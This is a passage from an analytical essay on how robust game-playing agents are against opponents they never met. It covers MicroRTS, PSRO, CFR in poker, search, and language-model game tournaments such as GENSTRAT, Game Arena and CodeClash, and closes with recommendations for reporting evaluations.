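An agent can also become more robust when the league stays the same. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to play MicroRTS, a much simplified relative of StarCraft. Both agents had the same basic network, number of training steps, scripted opponents and league. One learned only to win, while the other also learned to follow 16 commands, such as building a certain type of unit or expanding its economy. A separate component chose the commands during play.

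They then tested both agents in 100 games against each of twelve opponents. The table lists the four strongest separately and leaves out draws.

| Opponent, strongest first | Met in training? | Ordinary agent | Agent with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 1% | 34% |
| TMA | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| agent_sota | Yes | 61% | 93% |
| obiBotKenobi | No | 55% | 97% |
| Each of the other eight | Four of them | 96–100% | 96–100% |
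| Average over all twelve | | 84% | 92% |

A test against only the eight weaker opponents would have found no difference between the agents. The differences are statistically significant for three of the top four, and the small drop against TMA is not. (An appendix also lists two middling bots, droplet and aggrobot, as opponents where the agents differ, but the win rates against them are within two points of each other.)

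The ordinary agent's results look like overfitting to its training opponents. It won every game against TMA, which it had trained against, but only just beat obiBotKenobi, which it hadn't trained against and which Leenders and colleagues rate as weaker than TMA. Its 1% win rate against RAISocketAI is less surprising, because RAISocketAI is far stronger than obiBotKenobi. If Leenders and colleagues' ratings for this map are right and win odds multiply, an agent that wins 55% of games against obiBotKenobi should win about 7% against RAISocketAI.

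The agent with commands did worse against the best opponent, RAISocketAI, than the same calculation predicts. Its 97% win rate against obiBotKenobi predicts about 69% against RAISocketAI, but it won 34%. Its worst-case score still improved a great deal.

The agent mostly doesn't adapt its strategy to each opponent, so adaptation probably explains little of the gain. It used the same type of army against nearly everyone, and keeping one fixed set of commands for each opponent worked about as well. Leenders and colleagues attribute the gain to training with commands. Having to carry out many strategies may have made the agent better at the one it relies on, although the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. They trained each agent only once and tested on one map, so the gain could differ in another run.

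### Policy-space response oracles

Leagues choose opponents by rules of thumb. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the general scheme that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues proposed in 2017, can choose them by solving a game. PSRO starts with one or more policies and repeats the following loop:

1. Play all the policies against one another and fill in the matchup table.
2. Compute a mixture of the policies from the table, usually its Nash equilibrium.
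3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the set, and stop when training can't find one that gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the table starts with only always-rock. The best response is always-paper, so that is added. The equilibrium of the table is now to play paper every time, so the next policy added is always-scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium mixes them equally, which no policy can beat on average, and the loop stops. Training only against the latest version would cycle forever because it drops the earlier policies, which the table keeps.

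As in Nash averaging, adding copies of weak opponents makes no difference. In the invented tournament, the next policy would train against only the two strong agents.

If every best response is exact, the loop must eventually reach an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but exploitability may not fall for a long time. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture's exploitability is 1 with one or two policies and reaches 0 only with all three. A large game could need an enormous number of policies, each from a full training run. The table also grows with each policy added. AlphaStar's league saved almost 900 players, and a complete table for 900 would have more than 400,000 pairings.

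In large games, the best responses come from reinforcement learning, which can miss a weakness. Training can then stop while the weakness remains, and the result looks the same as an equilibrium. To help a search that can't find its first win, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the exploiter's networks to predict the results of games between the agents, instead of starting them at random. AlphaStar addresses the same problem by starting exploiters from networks that imitate people.

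### Aiming for an equilibrium directly

In poker, programs can approach an equilibrium without training separate opponents. The standard method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), uses regret, which is how much more a player would have won by choosing a different action. Suppose you throw rock against paper and lose 1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so your regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, you play each action in proportion to its total positive regret, so you throw paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds.

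CFR does this at every decision point in the game, for both players, over many rounds. The latest strategy may keep changing, but the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy's exploitability can't exceed the sum of the two players' average regrets. The guaranteed upper bound on that sum halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. None of the league methods has a comparable guarantee after a given amount of training.

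The best result came in 2015, when researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of CFR on heads-up limit hold'em. They reduced exploitability to less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand, so even a perfect exploiter would win almost nothing. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, because they calculated the best response instead of training one.

The guarantee covers only the game that the program solves. The no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested were built on simplified versions of the game, which is largely why they were so exploitable. The guarantee also does not hold with three or more players.

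Equilibrium play reduces average winnings too. In the experiments by Johanson and colleagues, the near-equilibrium program CFR5 lost to none of the listed opponents but won far less from the weak ones than tailored responses did.

### Searching during the game

An agent can also make fewer mistakes after training by searching ahead at each move. A policy network may choose badly in an unfamiliar position, but a search can find the opponent's winning reply if that reply is within the search depth. Search helped against a trained attacker in Legends of Code and Magic and against two top human players in Diplomacy.

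Deeper search did not protect KataGo from attackers that trained against it. Li, Schultz and colleagues found that hidden cards add another risk, because a worst-case opponent can mislead a program that uses its opponent's moves to guess their hand.

Some of SearchBot's protection may come only from its slowness, which kept researchers from training an exploiter directly against it. That protection should shrink as computers get faster, while any protection that comes from better judgement would last.

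### Which gains have faced a new exploiter?

| Remedy | Effect on ordinary results | Effect on worst case in a fixed set | Result against a new exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters in AlphaStar's league | Test Elo up from 1540 to 1824 | Not reported | Nobody trained one against the finished agent |
| ROA-Star's exploiters and scouting | Average up from 70% to 84% | Up from 1% to 44% | None trained, but professionals won 28 of 60 games |
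| Training with commands in MicroRTS | Average up from 84% to 92% | Up from 1% to 34% | None trained |
| CFR in limit hold'em | Wins less from weak players | No losses to the listed programs | Almost nothing to gain, by exact calculation |
| Search in Legends of Code and Magic | Level with the champion | Not reported | Attacker's win rate down from 90% to 62% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go | Slightly weaker in normal games | Earlier attacks nearly always fail | Attacker wins 59% |

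League methods have the largest measured gains against known opponents, but the least evidence on how they perform against new ones. Exploiters attacked the main agents throughout training, but each main agent could learn from the attacks, which made it harder to exploit than a frozen agent.

The missing test would need little compute compared with the training. AlphaStar's main agents each trained for about 190 billion steps, and one main exploiter's attempt took at most 4 billion, or about 2% of that. One failed attempt of that length would be weak evidence of robustness, because the exploiters were already struggling by the end of training. The ring attack on KataGo used 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. A similar share for AlphaStar would be about 27 billion steps, nearly seven times the most that any main exploiter trained for before being reset.

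## Does the pattern matter for language models and for learned policies outside games?

Researchers now rank language models on game play, using the same kinds of averages and ratings that hid PokerBot5's losses to the leaders. Few of these models learned any one game by self-play, so their weaknesses may differ from those of the Go and poker programs.

### Twelve models, fifty invented card games

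A language model may have read a lot about poker in training, which makes its poker results hard to interpret. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a generator that invents two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one of them, the deck has eight cards, players can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and a player loses three points for every King they hold at the end. Twelve models played 40,412 matches in 50 such games, and each pair swapped seats so that neither side gained from the deal.

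The researchers gave each model one rating in chips, fitted so that the difference between two models' ratings predicts the average margin between them. The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning 3 chips from the opponent counts as 6. The ratings run from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B. The higher-rated model came out ahead on average in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

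That count alone doesn't rule out a collapse, because an agent can do far worse than its rating predicts without changing who wins. Subtracting the published ratings gives a prediction for each pair. These four pairs were furthest from it:

| Pairing | Paired deals | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 against Claude Fable 5.1 | 80 | +0.19 | −0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | +0.27 | +0.84 |
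| Gemini 3.1 Pro against Llama 3.3 70B | 720 | +3.19 | +3.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 239 | +0.92 | +1.25 |

The two largest misses come from the two pairs with the fewest deals, which suggests they are due to luck. No model in the table does well overall but collapses against the leaders.

The order at the top is less certain. Nineteen pairs of models never played each other, and all of them include one of the three models added in September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Astra played only four opponents and was almost exactly level with two of the strongest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead comes from the 100 deals against Claude Fable 5.1. Without them, and with the other models' ratings unchanged, Astra would be at about +0.63, level with the next three models. Shadarevian and colleagues write that Astra may or may not be ahead of those three.

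The ratings are useful for predicting ordinary play. In ten newly generated games, the rankings they predicted had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual rankings. But every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know whom they were playing, so they couldn't study an opponent and plan against it. Nobody trained an exploiter either. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents also showed no sign of weakness before researchers attacked it.

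### Breaking even against a perfect player

Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal with a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal.

The frontier models may still be easy to exploit even though they break even against the equilibrium player. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock also breaks even against the equilibrium player, but loses every round to an opponent who always throws paper. The researchers' other measure has the same limitation. For each decision, they calculated how many chips the model gave up compared with the best action, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1% of its decisions, but a player who always throws rock would score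 100% on this measure.

The models do resemble always-rock in one way. The researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where equilibrium play is random. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, and Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. An opponent who knew a model's habits could exploit them, but would gain only about 0.02 chips a deal against Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average, and 0.13 against the weakest.

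These figures leave out any mistakes the model makes at its other decisions. They also cover only games small enough to solve exactly, whereas the models differed most on the hardest games, most of which are too large for that. The results are fairly good evidence that the best models lose little by playing predictably in small card games, but weak evidence about how exploitable they are in larger games.

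### One rating for ten games

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger tournament on Game Arena, the platform that also ran Grok 4's poker matches. By November 2026, 39 models had played 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word game. The researchers fit one rating per model across all ten games, weighting each game equally.

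An average over games can hide a weakness, just as an average over opponents can. When the researchers first released the ratings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level, at 247 and 243. Opus 5 won 54 of its 68 matches against Sol in checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, but it lost all eight at chess and 118 of 200 at poker. Opus 5 is much worse at chess than its overall rating suggests. Its separate chess rating is 442 points below Sol's, which gives it only about a 7% chance in each game, so the chess result isn't a collapse.

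Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single transitive strength can summarise a model, and that the ratings depend on which models and games they include. The ratings also depend on the schedule, because the organisers play fewer games between two models once the fitted ratings show which is better. Pairs within 40 points of each other played about 96% of the maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. This cut the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

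This is a sensible way to rank models, but it is poorly suited to finding a specialist. An exploiter that beats the champion and loses to everyone else would have a rating far below the champion's, so the organisers' program would soon stop pairing them. In simulations, it stopped after two games in nearly every pairing with a rating gap of at least 400 points. The schedule also changed the ratings. When the researchers removed each of the top three models in simulations and added it back, the program gave it more games against close rivals, and its rating ended 61 to 71 points lower than before.

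### When models write the players

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) tested language models as programmers instead of players. Two models each write a program for a contest such as poker or a tank battle, and the programs compete. Each model can then read the logs and revise its program before the next round. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each in six kinds of contest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating and won 69.9% of its tournaments, but it won no rounds against a program written by a human expert.

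This result resembles that of agent X, which came first in its tournament and was helpless against the strongest opponents, but it may not be the same failure, because the expert's program has no rating on the same scale. If all eight models write much weaker programs than an expert does, a rating would predict losing every round. The result does show that a field of language models can lack a really strong opponent, so coming first in it is weaker evidence of strength than it seems.

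In a further test, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how far the models are behind human-written programs, but the published results are ambiguous. They ranked 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and had four models work their way up each ranking. A model's score is the rank of the highest-placed program it beat.

| Model | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble rank reached | Core War rating | Core War rank reached |
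|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

The test can't show whether the ratings hold up against human opponents until someone clarifies whether rank 1 is the strongest or the weakest program. The researchers call GPT-5 mini's results the best, which would mean that it beat nearly all the human programs and that the models' order reverses their ratings in ten of the twelve possible comparisons. If rank 1 is the strongest program, as in most rankings, GPT-5 mini beat almost none of them, and the order matches the ratings in ten of the twelve. That interpretation also fits the researchers' conclusion that a substantial gap remains between models and human experts.

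CodeClash lets models learn about an opponent, but they often failed to recover from a defeat. After losing a round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next one less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Part of that drop is expected, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again. Still, after five losses in a row, Sonnet won fewer than 15% of the next rounds and every other model won fewer than 10%, which suggests that an opponent that finds a winning approach can keep using it.

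### From opponents to inputs

A policy outside a game may have no opponent, but someone else may still choose its inputs. An average score weights each situation by how often it came up in testing. Those weights no longer apply if someone can deliberately create the situations that the policy handles badly.

Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random situations has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure. But someone who finds such a situation and can recreate it can make the system fail every time. If such people account for 1% of its use, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

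Wang and colleagues concluded from their work on Go that even superhuman systems can fail in surprising ways, but they cautioned that their results don't establish how common such weaknesses are and that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable case for robustness, because the programs are extremely skilled and the game is narrow and inherently adversarial. They still failed to defend KataGo, which suggested to them that robustness is hard to achieve even in the easiest settings.

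DeepMind presented its StarCraft work as a way towards robust agents that could cope with complex real-world domains, but AlphaStar's ladder games hadn't tested how easily people could exploit it.

KataGo is a counterexample to the idea that enough skill guarantees robustness, but it can't show that a particular driving system or robot has a similar weakness. Finding out requires searching for situations that the system handles badly.

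Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did such a search on TiZero, a strong agent for a football video game. The method repeatedly changed the starting situation, rather than training a new opponent, and looked for cases where TiZero did much worse than another policy would have. It kept the worst cases it found for each of 160 areas of the pitch so that it would find a variety of mistakes. One published example involves offside.

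This type of test is closer to what a car or robot needs, because unusual situations arise even when nobody is trying to cause them. Samvelyan writes that coping with unseen situations is crucial for safety in autonomous vehicles and robotics. That is a good reason to run such searches there, but it isn't evidence of what they would find. The thesis's driving experiments took place in a simulated racing game. The track and the rival that were each hardest on average did not necessarily make the hardest combination, which suggests it's worth varying conditions and opponents together when testing.

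The thesis also reports that an automated search found a wide range of prompts that led language models to produce unwanted output, and that this kind of testing helped make Meta's Llama 3 models safer.

### How far does the argument carry?

Many systems have no adversary. Nobody gains much by confusing a program that predicts how much bread a shop will sell, so its average error under realistic conditions is the right measure. For the same reason, X was the right entry for a server full of beginners.

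The people around a system can change their behaviour once they get used to it, as Gray and colleagues noted about Diplomacy. If drivers learn that an automated car always gives way, some may start cutting in front of it. They wouldn't think of themselves as attackers, but they would be choosing the car's inputs. Tests with drivers who hadn't learned this would then no longer predict how well the car performs.

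Games also reward exploitation unusually well. A successful attack wins the game, and the final score immediately shows whether the attack worked, which is the feedback a learning algorithm needs. By contrast, someone who confuses a warehouse robot usually gains nothing and may not find out what happened. I expect the argument to apply least to systems that work with people who share their goals, and most to fraud detection and computer security, where attackers profit and often see results quickly.

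Even a game leaderboard can exaggerate the conflict between players. Plomecka and colleagues record every match as a win, a draw or a loss, including bargaining matches in which both players score zero if they can't agree. An agent that accepts slightly less than its partner in a deal that suits both may therefore have a poor record without a serious weakness.

Attackers usually need a lot of practice too, and practice against language models is expensive. In the Game Arena tournament, an average 100-hand poker match cost about $35, counting both players. KataGo's adversary practised on about a million games. That many poker matches would cost about $35 million, or less if the attacker used a cheap program of its own and paid only for the target's moves. A million of the tournament's much shorter bargaining matches would cost about $560,000. The cost per turn ranged from 0.13 cents for the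 cheapest of the most cost-effective models to nearly 28 cents for the top-rated one. Cost therefore protects some models far more than others, and that protection will shrink if prices fall.

A description of the opponent's strategy can replace some of that practice. In another part of GENSTRAT, three models wrote programs to play 20 of the card games, and other models played against these programs with or without a full description of their strategies. In five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could score the responses from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and 1.02 with it (scores above 1 come from sampling error), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.71 to 1.01. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. A capable model can therefore find a nearly perfect counter-strategy in a small game from a description alone.

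Access to the opponent's program helped much less in CodeClash. Yang and colleagues gave three models a copy of their opponent's Core War program from the previous round. GPT-5's win rate rose by 7.8 points, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell. GPT-5 looked at its opponent's code in only 13% of rounds and Sonnet in 99%, so reading the code doesn't explain who gained. Access may have helped more with the card-game programs partly because they came with plain descriptions of every move, whereas the Core War players had to work out a strategy from code.

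An attacker's need to practice against a system protects it less once somebody has found an attack that others can copy, as happened when people copied the ring attack from KataGo's adversary.

### What to report about the opponents

An evaluation report should list the opponents, say which are versions of the same program, and give the result and number of games for every pairing. GENSTRAT does this for its twelve models, so readers can see how much of Astra's lead depends on 100 deals. The report should also explain how the organisers chose the pairings and what they counted. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by matches won instead of chips, the order changed noticeably (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77), because counting wins favours models that win often but by small margins.

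The agent's worst result belongs next to its average, along with the opponent's name, that opponent's results against everyone else and the result the ratings predict. If the agent plays several games, each game needs its own figures. Li and colleagues avoided relying on Elo for their game-playing programs by using Soft Condorcet Optimization and AlphaRank, which don't assume transitive strength but also don't replace the matchup table. AlphaRank scores agents by how well they would survive in an evolving population.

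Developers should also state which opponents they used while building the agent. Li and colleagues warn that choosing programs by their results against a fixed opponent risks overfitting to that opponent's flaws. They dealt with this by replacing the opponent with the best program so far whenever progress levelled off. Results against opponents not used in development are better evidence and should be reported separately.

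A report should also describe what the opponents could learn, including whether they remembered earlier games, how many they played in a row, and whether they had access to the agent's code or could run it themselves. It should state whether anyone trained an exploiter and, if so, its training budget, its win rate at different stages of training, and whether the same method had found weaknesses in other agents.

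These results apply only to the exact agent tested, including the software around the model. Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models after updating the software that connects them to the games. The eight models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, while the ratings of the 15 unchanged entries moved by at most 27. An attack that fails against one version might work against another, so a report should identify the version and its settings.

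A useful entry can be short. For GPT-6 Astra in GENSTRAT, it might read: "The four opponents were all language models. The test used 690 paired deals, with no memory between deals. The lowest average margin was −0.05, against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test included no trained exploiter."
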